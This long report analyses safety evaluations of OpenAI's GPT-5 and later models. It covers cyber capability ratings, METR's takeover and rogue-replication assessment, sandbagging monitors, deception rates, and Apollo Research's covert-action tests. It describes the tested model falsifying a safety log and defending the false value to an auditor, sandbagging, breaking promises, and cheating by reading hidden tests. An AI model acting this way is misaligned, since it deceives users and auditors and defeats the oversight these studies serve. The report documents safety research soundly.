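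OpenAI-Proof Q&A comes closest to the work of an experienced colleague. The model gets the code and records from a real project and has to work out, for example, why performance unexpectedly fell or why a training run produced strange measurements. The test has 20 problems, each of which took an OpenAI team more than a day. Solving one would score 5%, so the 2% score is presumably an average over repeated attempts, such as one success in 60.

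A model that almost never diagnoses such problems is a poor substitute for a mid-career research engineer, even if it writes code well when told what to write. The low score is therefore better evidence about the High threshold than the high score on SWE-bench Verified. The threshold's definition concerns how much faster OpenAI's researchers work with the model, but none of the six tests measured that. METR considered a much larger effect and judged it unlikely that gpt-5-thinking would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold.

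### When a low score is strong evidence

A high score shows that a model can do a task, provided it didn't cheat or remember the answer, but a low score is strong evidence of inability only if the task was solvable and the testers tried thoroughly to get the model's best performance. Researchers call this effort elicitation. The short solutions on the cyber range are a reason to doubt that OpenAI's elicitation was always thorough.

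OpenAI replaced OpenAI-Proof Q&A when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, partly because a review had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. It did not say how many. If half were unsolvable, gpt-5-thinking's score on the rest would be about 4%, which would barely change the conclusion about GPT-5.

The fault matters more for later models. The best score OpenAI reported in March 2026 was still only 8.33%, by GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI used the test as part of its case that GPT-5.4 Thinking was below High. The test itself may have caused some of the apparent lack of progress. On its replacement, a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, which was still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

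### How long the conclusions lasted

OpenAI's newer models surpassed GPT-5's cybersecurity result within months. GPT-5.2 Thinking, part of the generation ChatGPT was using in December 2025, passed all five scenarios that gpt-5-thinking had failed without hints. A pass required only one success in 16 tries, but gpt-5-thinking had not succeeded once in 30.

OpenAI then treated GPT-5.3 Codex, another coding model, as High in cybersecurity. On 5 March 2026 it did the same with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to get the corresponding safeguards. By then OpenAI had expanded the range to 15 scenarios, of which GPT-5.3 Codex passed 12 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 11. GPT-5.4 Thinking had also passed all the early-warning thresholds. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High abilities but could no longer rule them out, so it applied the designation as a precaution, as it had for GPT-5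 in biology.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested later models in the three areas that Pattern Labs had used for gpt-5-thinking.

| Average success rate | gpt-5-thinking (August 2025) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 35% | 73% | 100% |
| Attacking simulated networks | 49% | 88% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 48% | 52% |

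The columns are not strictly comparable because the sets of challenges differed and Irregular allowed GPT-5.4 Thinking up to 1,000 turns, compared with 50 for gpt-5-thinking. Better elicitation may therefore account for part of the gain. But the evasion rate hardly changed in a year, even with the extra turns. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3 Codex also failed the range scenario in which defensive software could lock them out. An attacker who cannot stay hidden has trouble operating at scale, so evasion remained an obstacle even as the other two abilities improved quickly.

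"Below High" was a short-lived finding about one generation of models, and OpenAI had to repeat the assessment with every release. The later results don't mean that OpenAI misclassified gpt-5-thinking, because they concern other models.

The classifications then rose further.

| Model | Date | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | Below High | Below High |
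| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High |

The July ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. The main evidence came from tests on real software, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. Experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. The operating-system attack took less than 12 hours. OpenAI had by then retired its capture-the-flag challenges because they had become so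 easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Irregular still saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both are Critical in cybersecurity and that Astra is the first model it has released outside the company at High in AI self-improvement. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same ratings. Sol remains below High in self-improvement but is the model OpenAI recommends for everyday work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Fifteen months after GPT-5, OpenAI's everyday model was therefore two levels above gpt-5-thinking in cybersecurity.

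## METR's assessment of autonomy

OpenAI used its own benchmarks to measure how well gpt-5-thinking could do parts of an AI researcher's job. METR, which had three weeks with the model, considered a more extreme risk, that an AI system could escape human control. METR accepts no payment for such evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI and other developers give it access to their models and credits to use them.

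### The three risks

METR examined whether gpt-5-thinking could do any of the following:

- make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, which could set off a rapid series of ever more powerful models
- seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, for example by sandbagging, or sabotage the development of other AI systems
- survive and gather resources outside human control while evading attempts to shut it down, which METR calls rogue replication

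In a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR described the tenfold speed-up and rogue replication as precursors to an AI takeover. METR thinks a model capable of neither probably poses a low risk of takeover, though it acknowledges that a takeover could happen in other ways.

METR's finding on this point does not rule out a large effect on AI research, because a tenfold speedup is a very high threshold. A model that tripled the speed of OpenAI's researchers would fall well short of it but still transform the company's work.

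### How METR computes a time horizon

None of these abilities is easy to test directly. METR instead measured something all three would require, the ability to complete long tasks without help. It expresses the result as a time horizon, which it computes as follows:

1. METR assembles a set of self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used in August 2025 had 170 tasks, from ones that take a person seconds to ones that take many hours.
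2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR averages the successful times (using the geometric mean) to get the task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on an expert's estimate.
3. The AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. If the model passed by cheating, METR counts the attempt as a failure.
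4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

where *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that one kind of problem does not dominate the fit.

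METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope (*β*) of about 0.83. On that curve, the model's success rate would fall gradually as tasks get longer, from about 90% on ten-minute tasks to about 25% on eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the number measures the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work by itself, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times used to measure difficulty resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

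The 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and GPT-5's reliability varied widely from task to task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The result and its uncertainty

According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work, gpt-5-thinking had a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes. This 50% increase in the nearly four months between the two releases is consistent with METR's earlier finding that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

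The interval is wide mainly because METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR calculates it by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and redoing the fit. A different, equally reasonable set of tasks could have halved or doubled the result. But METR gave GPT-5 and o3 the same tasks, and a set that happens to suit one will usually suit the other. The evidence that GPT-5 improved on o3 is therefore stronger than their overlapping intervals suggest.

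The interval also leaves out errors in the human times. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks, 31 of them lasting eight hours or more.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1h 34m (48m to 2h 45m) | 2h 1m (1h 14m to 3h 21m) | +29% |
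| GPT-5 | 2h 18m (1h 8m to 4h 41m) | 3h 34m (1h 57m to 8h) | +55% |

The new estimate for GPT-5 lies within the original interval, but the change from the August figure is larger than the difference METR first measured between GPT-5 and o3. METR later found a mistake in its curve-fitting and corrected it on 3 March 2026, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even a full 20% reduction would leave GPT-5 at about 2 hours 50 minutes, so the August figure was probably somewhat too low.

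METR also checked whether broken tasks had lowered GPT-5's score. It examined the model's failures and found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and that METR was confident it lacked the skill to solve. In November, METR identified seven other tasks as problematic, for instance because their instructions were ambiguous. Removing those seven raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, to just under three hours. None of these adjustments brings the model close to the level METR was worried about, which it later placed above 20 hours.

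### What METR observed and what OpenAI told it

METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to check gpt-5-thinking's reasoning in 789 runs for sandbagging, and found no clear evidence that the model was hiding its ability. This result cannot rule out isolated cases, since even a stronger monitor that METR later built on GPT-5 detected only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. It is stronger evidence that the model did not underperform throughout the tests and write down its reasons for doing so.

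METR's staff also read some of the model's reasoning themselves. They found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and adjusted its approach to the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified its task as METR's "Fix Embedding", which it may have seen in training because METR had published it. In other runs it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation. Apollo Research measured how often the model recognised that it was being tested in Apollo's own tests.

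The review also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). These cases provide some evidence about the method, because they show that misconduct was often visible in the model's reasoning. However, some of the reasoning contained non-standard language, which makes it harder for a person or a monitor to interpret.

METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer other questions. It sent the company a new "assurance checklist" about how OpenAI had trained the model and what its researchers knew. OpenAI's answers supported METR's interpretation of the tests, but METR had no comparable evidence of its own.

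| Question | What METR observed | What OpenAI told METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the tests bring out the model's full ability? | Some failures that METR was confident were genuine | It knew of no techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance |
| Was the model hiding its ability? | No clear sandbagging in 789 monitored runs | It had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities |
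| Is the written reasoning a reliable guide? | Reasoning that revealed cheating and awareness of tests | It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| Could the model be a sudden leap? | A time horizon in line with the trend | The results fitted the increase in training compute, and no known evidence contradicted them |

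OpenAI's answer about training matters most because, if the company had penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought, the model might have learned to leave them out, and 789 clean transcripts would be very weak evidence. METR could not inspect the training to check. When it used a similar checklist in November, METR said it had not independently verified OpenAI's answers and was assuming they were true.

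METR still considered the checklist a real advance and said that OpenAI's information gave it much higher confidence than in earlier pre-release evaluations. Specific written answers help because a developer that knows of a problem must either disclose it or make a false statement. But the public cannot read the full exchange. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that METR had redacted the checklist's detailed wording from its GPT-5 report, along with some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

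METR's independence was further limited in its reports on the two later OpenAI models because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The two sides understood informally that this review was only for confidential information, and METR said it changed no conclusions as a result. It also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluations as formal oversight.

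### The four conclusions

METR tentatively reached four conclusions about gpt-5-thinking:

1. It was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold.
2. It was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers strategically about its capabilities to a significant degree, or to sabotage further AI development.
3. It was unlikely to be capable of rogue replication.
4. These conclusions held with some margin. They would probably remain true after a further improvement no greater than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

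METR explained the reasoning behind the tenfold claim in November. If people have to spend even a tenth of the original work time reviewing and correcting an AI's output, the total speed-up cannot exceed ten. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require almost complete automation with very little checking. A model that fails a fifth of half-hour tasks is far from reliable enough for that.

METR also had evidence that benchmark scores overstate how useful models are in practice. In a randomised trial with early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it made them faster. The trial preceded GPT-5 and so did not measure its effect on programmers, but it is a good reason not to convert a two-hour time horizon directly into hours of work saved.

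Rogue replication would be even harder. The model would have to keep itself running for long periods while fraud investigators and the police tried to stop it, and one bad mistake could end the attempt. METR noted that AI agents at the time could solve programming tasks that take a person hours, yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

The conclusion about deception and sabotage has the weakest support. METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and it acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests on purpose. It thought this unlikely because faking consistent results without leaving traces would take far more skill than existing models had shown. But low measured skill is poor evidence when the model may have faked the measurement. METR addressed this problem partly with outside evidence,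 such as the steady trend across models, and partly with OpenAI's assurances, so the case against sabotage depends more heavily on those assurances than the case against rogue replication does.

### How the margin held up

METR made its first check three months later, when it measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That was about 18% longer than GPT-5's on the same scale, while the gain from o3 to GPT-5 had been about 50%. The new model was therefore well within the margin. METR also gave it two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each, and GPT-5 had also failed at both.

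In the same report, METR redefined the margin using a forecast for the next six months. Its earlier definition, that a finding holds until models become much more capable, was somewhat circular and gave no indication of when the finding would expire. For the forecast, METR extrapolated the growth in OpenAI's time horizons, allowed for OpenAI using equally capable models internally 60 days before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be unlikely to pose either of the two takeover risks. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

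OpenAI's public models stayed well below the worst case. METR estimated horizons of roughly six hours for those released between December 2025 and March 2026. However, the original margin did not last long. On the larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 1.8 times o3's, and another gain of that size would bring it to about 6 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5.2 reached about six and a half hours in December 2025. The intervals are so wide that the exact date means little, but METR's August finding seems to have covered only about four months of further releases.

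When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its method for estimating time horizons largely stopped working, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated Sol's attempts to cheat. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

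| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success changed Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold, whereas it had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR did not consider any of the three figures for Sol robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR's own test suite therefore contributed much less to this conclusion than it had for GPT-5.

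METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a broader assessment, found a smaller margin of safety. It covers the most capable models in internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents using these models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. This is consistent with the August 2025 finding, because the models were newer and starting an unauthorised process is much easier than surviving independently. METR gave one verdict for all four companies, so the report does not show whether OpenAI's agents were better or worse than the others.

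### Later evidence on sabotage

METR left general sabotage of AI companies out of its November assessment. The organization had found it increasingly difficult to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

The best later evidence on GPT-5 comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which placed GPT-5 and three Claude models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Another model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. The assistants' tasks included making an AI less inclined to preserve itself, and in some versions that AI was the assistant itself. Each task offered ways to do the work badly on purpose.

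Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked some of them and found only false alarms. Unlike two of the Claude models, GPT-5 rarely or never refused the work.

These results support METR's conclusion, but METR mainly asked whether gpt-5-thinking was able to deceive its developers, while the British team tested whether GPT-5 was inclined to sabotage research when it had the chance. Souly and colleagues could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so they could not tell whether it suspected a test. They also modelled the simulated workplace on Anthropic's coding tool and chose many tasks based on how Claude models had behaved, which made the study less likely to find weaknesses specific to GPT-5. A model that sabotages only when confident of escaping detection could still have passed.

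METR obtained a similar result with three scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail, leak information or let someone die. GPT-5 did none of these in ten runs of each scenario. METR could not see the model's reasoning in these runs either.

### Why the tests came late

METR gave gpt-5-thinking a favourable verdict, with an unusual qualification. It said that if it had found a serious risk of any of the three kinds, the best time to act would have been before it got access to the model.

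METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay from seven months earlier, explains why. Testing just before release makes sense for a car or a toy, because the danger begins when customers use it. But an AI model that can automate research or replicate itself could do harm while only its developer is using it, for example by sabotaging research inside the company or copying itself elsewhere. Thieves could also steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. Withdrawing a model from the public stops misuse through the product, but someone can still steal the weights.

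METR thinks testing before release can prevent many harms that outside users might cause, including hacking and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's biology safeguards, for example, address a danger that grows when more people can use the model. The release to all ChatGPT users affected the risks METR studied much less, since OpenAI already had the trained model and could use it internally.

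The margin was arguably the most useful part of METR's work on GPT-5. A finding about only the finished model came too late to affect how OpenAI had trained it or used it internally, but one that also covered the next improvement gave some information about models OpenAI might still be developing. METR recommended going further, with tests before widespread internal use, forecasts of a model's abilities before training, and stronger security and monitoring inside the company.

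By 2026 METR had begun to assess companies periodically instead of waiting for releases. In the February–March exercise, the four developers gave it access to their best internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The developers had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the exercise's design, and that it had left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the risk.

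## Deception in ordinary use and in Apollo Research's tests

METR asked whether gpt-5-thinking could deceive its developers badly enough to threaten their control of it. OpenAI also tested for a more ordinary kind of deception, in which a model misleads its user. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by reporting the results of a program the model never ran. OpenAI measures factual errors, such as the wrong date for a battle, separately.

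OpenAI had seen deception in o3, which sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, called unfinished work finished, or invented past experiences. Models may pick up some of this behavior from human writing, but reinforcement learning can also teach it. If a grader cannot distinguish a real solution from a convincing fake, it rewards both, and the model learns to fake solutions.

### Training on impossible tasks

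To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. It built these exercises around situations in which earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive:

- programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access or a task far too large to finish
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
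- requests that lacked something essential, such as a question about an image that was not there

OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on four tests.

| Test | Situation | Measure | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding deception | Programming tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive answers | 17% | 47% |
| Broken tools | Browsing tasks in which the tools fail | Deceptive answers | 11% | 61% |
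| Missing image | Questions about scientific charts, without the charts | Deceptive answers | 9% | 87% |
| AbstentionBench | Questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information | Recall: share on which the model rightly held back | 53% | 44% |

On the first three tests, the share of deceptive answers fell by 64% to 90%. In the programming tasks, gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark from other researchers, where gpt-5-thinking answered 47% of the questions it should have left unanswered, compared with 56% for o3, a reduction of about a sixth.

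The three tests with large gains closely resemble the training exercises, while AbstentionBench does so less. The model probably learned to admit failure in the situations OpenAI had trained it on, and the habit carried over only partly to others. Some of the difference may also come from what the tests measure, since answering a badly posed question is often a mistake rather than deception.

OpenAI reported none of these results for gpt-5-main. It said deception is much harder to study in models without a readable chain of thought. This is true of answers that misrepresent a model's reasoning, but a tester doesn't need a chain of thought to notice that a model has described a chart it never received.

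### How often the monitor found deception in ordinary conversations

The four tests create situations that invite deception, so they cannot show how often it happens in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the chains of thought from a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% from o3.

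The monitor makes mistakes in both directions. On a set of conversations that OpenAI had already sorted into deceptive and honest ones, its precision was 81%, so about a fifth of what it flagged was honest. Its recall was 84%, so it missed about a sixth of the deceptive conversations. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the missed cases:

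0.021 × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 0.020, or 2.0%

The two kinds of error almost cancel out. The same correction changes the figure for o3 from 4.8% to 4.6%.

However, the correction holds only if the monitor's precision and recall are the same in real traffic as on OpenAI's test set. Precision is especially likely to differ, because it depends on how common deception is. Suppose half the conversations in the test set were deceptive. A precision of 81% would then mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. It cannot have wrongly flagged that large a share in real traffic, where it flagged only 2.1% of all responses. OpenAI did not publish the makeup of the test set, so nobody outside the company can adjust for it properly.

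The false-alarm rate makes a big difference when deception is rare. The figures below assume that the monitor still catches 84% of deceptive responses.

| Honest responses wrongly flagged | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | True rate, o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 3.4% |

If the monitor caught a smaller share of deceptive responses in real traffic than on the test set, the true rates would be higher. The comparison between the models is more reliable than either rate, because false alarms that affect both models equally make the improvement look smaller than it is. The comparison could still mislead if gpt-5-thinking's deception were harder to spot in its reasoning than o3's.

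If 2% of gpt-5-thinking's answers were deceptive, someone who received 20 a day would get a deceptive one about every two and a half days. Many of these would be minor. OpenAI sorted the flagged responses by type and found that gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on every type except deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite. OpenAI still called it "concerning" that the model might deceive users in a small fraction of interactions despite training meant to prevent deception.

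It is also unclear how closely the tested version matched the one people used. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what AI companies disclose after a release, notes that OpenAI offers developers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 but reported its safety results only under general names such as gpt-5-thinking. Outsiders trying to repeat a measurement therefore cannot tell which version to use.

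### Deception in the next two models

OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two newer models.

| Share of deceptive responses | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real or representative traffic | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Coding deception | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
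| Broken tools | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 9% | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |

The GPT-5 figures come from the August tests, which did not separate the missing-image questions by answer format, so small differences between these and later figures mean little. But the deception rate in ordinary traffic more than tripled with GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 to a level OpenAI described as slightly lower than GPT-5's. For about a month, therefore, the reasoning model in ChatGPT was much more deceptive than the one OpenAI had tested in August.

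On the missing-image test, GPT-5.2 lost the gains that GPT-5 had made. OpenAI attributed part of this to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, which prevented the model from saying that the image was missing. The format requirement cannot explain the 54% rate on the other prompts. In some of the coding failures, the task did not match the code provided, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the entire program from scratch. OpenAI considered this unintended but arguably benign.

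GPT-5.2 was the least deceptive of the three models in ordinary traffic but the most deceptive on two of the staged tests. A good score on these tests is poor evidence that a model rarely deceives in real use, and vice versa. OpenAI had both kinds of evidence for GPT-5, which did better than o3 on each.

Later models did better on the staged tests. OpenAI reported that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was four times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to misrepresent its programming work and ten times as likely to fail to admit that a search tool was missing.

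### Apollo Research's tests of covert action

Apollo Research studies "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Its tests measure covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. This definition is broader than OpenAI's own measure of deception because it includes misleading someone other than the user, such as an inspector.

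Apollo gave gpt-5-thinking 26 tests with more than 180 scenarios and over 4,600 runs. OpenAI reported that the model acted covertly in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking. Apollo designed the scenarios to elicit deception, so these percentages are not estimates of how often it occurs in normal use.

Among other things, gpt-5-thinking broke explicit promises never to use a forbidden tool. It also sandbagged on one of Apollo's tests to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. METR found no clear sandbagging in its own runs, but this is compatible with Apollo's finding because METR's tasks, unlike Apollo's, gave the model no reason to underperform. The model can sandbag when the scenario rewards it, even though it probably did not do so throughout METR's tests.

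Apollo had limited access to the model's reasoning and found that the model reasoned deceptively before acting covertly, so simple confusion is unlikely to explain the results. The finding is also mildly reassuring, because a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch such behaviour.

The 28% for the helpful-only version suggests that gpt-5-thinking mostly behaves honestly because of its safety training, since a version without that training can deceive and often does. However, OpenAI trained the helpful-only version to comply with almost anything, including instructions to pursue a goal at all costs, so its behaviour may exaggerate how deceptive the model would have been before either kind of training.

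### The falsified log

The Log Falsification test shows how much the wording of an instruction can matter. The model works for an organisation that has to stay within a safety limit. It has one tool for taking measurements and another for reporting them to an auditor. The measurements exceed the limit, and an honest report would lead regulators to shut the operation down. In the audit that follows, the model can correct or defend a false report.

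The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, also states a goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service. In half of the comparison, Apollo added that this was the model's only goal and its sole measure of success. The results come from *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research's fuller account of the tests.

| Goal | Behaviour | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only |
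| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Reported a false value | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Ordinary | Defended it in the audit | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Strong | Reported a false value | 1% | 21% | 99% |
| Strong | Defended it in the audit | 1% | 18% | 99% |

With the stronger wording, gpt-5-thinking falsified about one report in five, up from about one in thirty. It rarely corrected a false value when given the chance, and in most runs where it had reported one, it defended it.

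When the model stayed honest, it often worked through the priorities OpenAI had taught it and concluded that falsifying the report would be wrong. When it lied under the strong goal, it typically reasoned that the goal in the system prompt overrode its usual policy of honesty. With the ordinary goal, it sometimes came up with elaborate excuses instead. In one run where it had to report a refrigerator's temperature, it invented a backup refrigerator and made up a reading for it. In other cases, Apollo Research saw the model rationalise an action that another part of its reasoning had recognised as deceptive.

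On this test, gpt-5-thinking did far worse than o3, although it acted covertly about half as often across the whole set. The overall average is so a poor guide for a company that wants to use the model for compliance reports. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks may not have helped much here, because it rewarded the model for being honest with a user about its own failures, while in this scenario the model lies to an outsider on its employer's behalf.

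Ordinary ChatGPT users don't write system prompts, so few would have created this situation by accident. But developers routinely write system prompts, and they could use gpt-5-thinking from the day of the release. A developer who tells a model that nothing matters except one target may only mean to keep it focused.

### What Apollo corrected

After the release, Apollo Research revised its overall results.

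| Rate of covert action | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card | 8% | 4% | 28% |
| Revised | 5.12% | 2.46% | 28.36% |

Apollo attributed the lower figures to a stricter definition of covert action in one environment, the Impossible Coding Task. The task gives the model an unsolvable programming problem and tests whether it submits work and falsely claims to have solved it. gpt-5-thinking acted covertly in 57% of these runs under the original definition and 2.1% under the stricter one.

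Apollo calculated the revised rate as an average over 24 environments. If each counts equally, the change in this one environment lowers the average by about 2.3 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the old and new figures for gpt-5-thinking, so some other detail of the calculation must have changed as well. This environment alone could also have accounted for more than half of the original 4%.

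The correction hardly changed the ratio between gpt-5-thinking and o3, so the newer model still acted covertly about half as often. The absolute rates are much less dependable. The GPT-5 system card reported a rate of 8% for o3, and the revision reported 5.12%, but OpenAI and Apollo's September study of scheming reported 13% using a set of tests of the same size. How common deception appears in these tests can vary considerably depending on what the researchers decided to count.

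The correction also removed one of the more worrying claims about GPT-5. OpenAI reported in the system card that the model showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. Apollo had taken this as some evidence that the model behaved better when it suspected a test.

With improved grading, Apollo still found a very weak correlation between awareness of being tested and covert action across 3,110 pooled runs (*r* = −0.051, *p* = 0.004). It accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in behaviour and reflected differences between environments. If a model often cheats and rarely suspects a test in one environment, but rarely cheats and often suspects a test in another, pooling the two will make suspicion appear to go with honesty, even if it makes no difference within either. Under the original definition, the Impossible Coding Task had a very high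 rate of covert action and little awareness, so it strengthened this kind of false pattern.

Within most individual environments, Apollo found no significant relationship between recognising a test and acting covertly. The one exception was Covert Rule Violation, where the model was more likely to act covertly in runs where it recognised an alignment test (*r* = 0.271). Apollo attributes this to the model thinking much harder about the ethical conflict in the runs where it broke the rule, which would give it more chances to mention a test. Apollo therefore no longer considers the overall correlation clear evidence that GPT-5 changes its behaviour when it suspects a test.

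### Why good behaviour remained hard to interpret

Apollo separated two kinds of awareness. "Grader awareness" means reasoning about the purpose of a scenario and which behaviour it rewards. "Alignment evaluation awareness" is narrower and means recognising a test of honesty or ethics. Apollo used o3 to look for both in the model's reasoning, and a single remark was enough to count as awareness.

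| Kind of awareness | All runs | Runs with covert action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader awareness | 48.0% | 72.4% |
| Alignment evaluation awareness | 14.4% | 7.2% |

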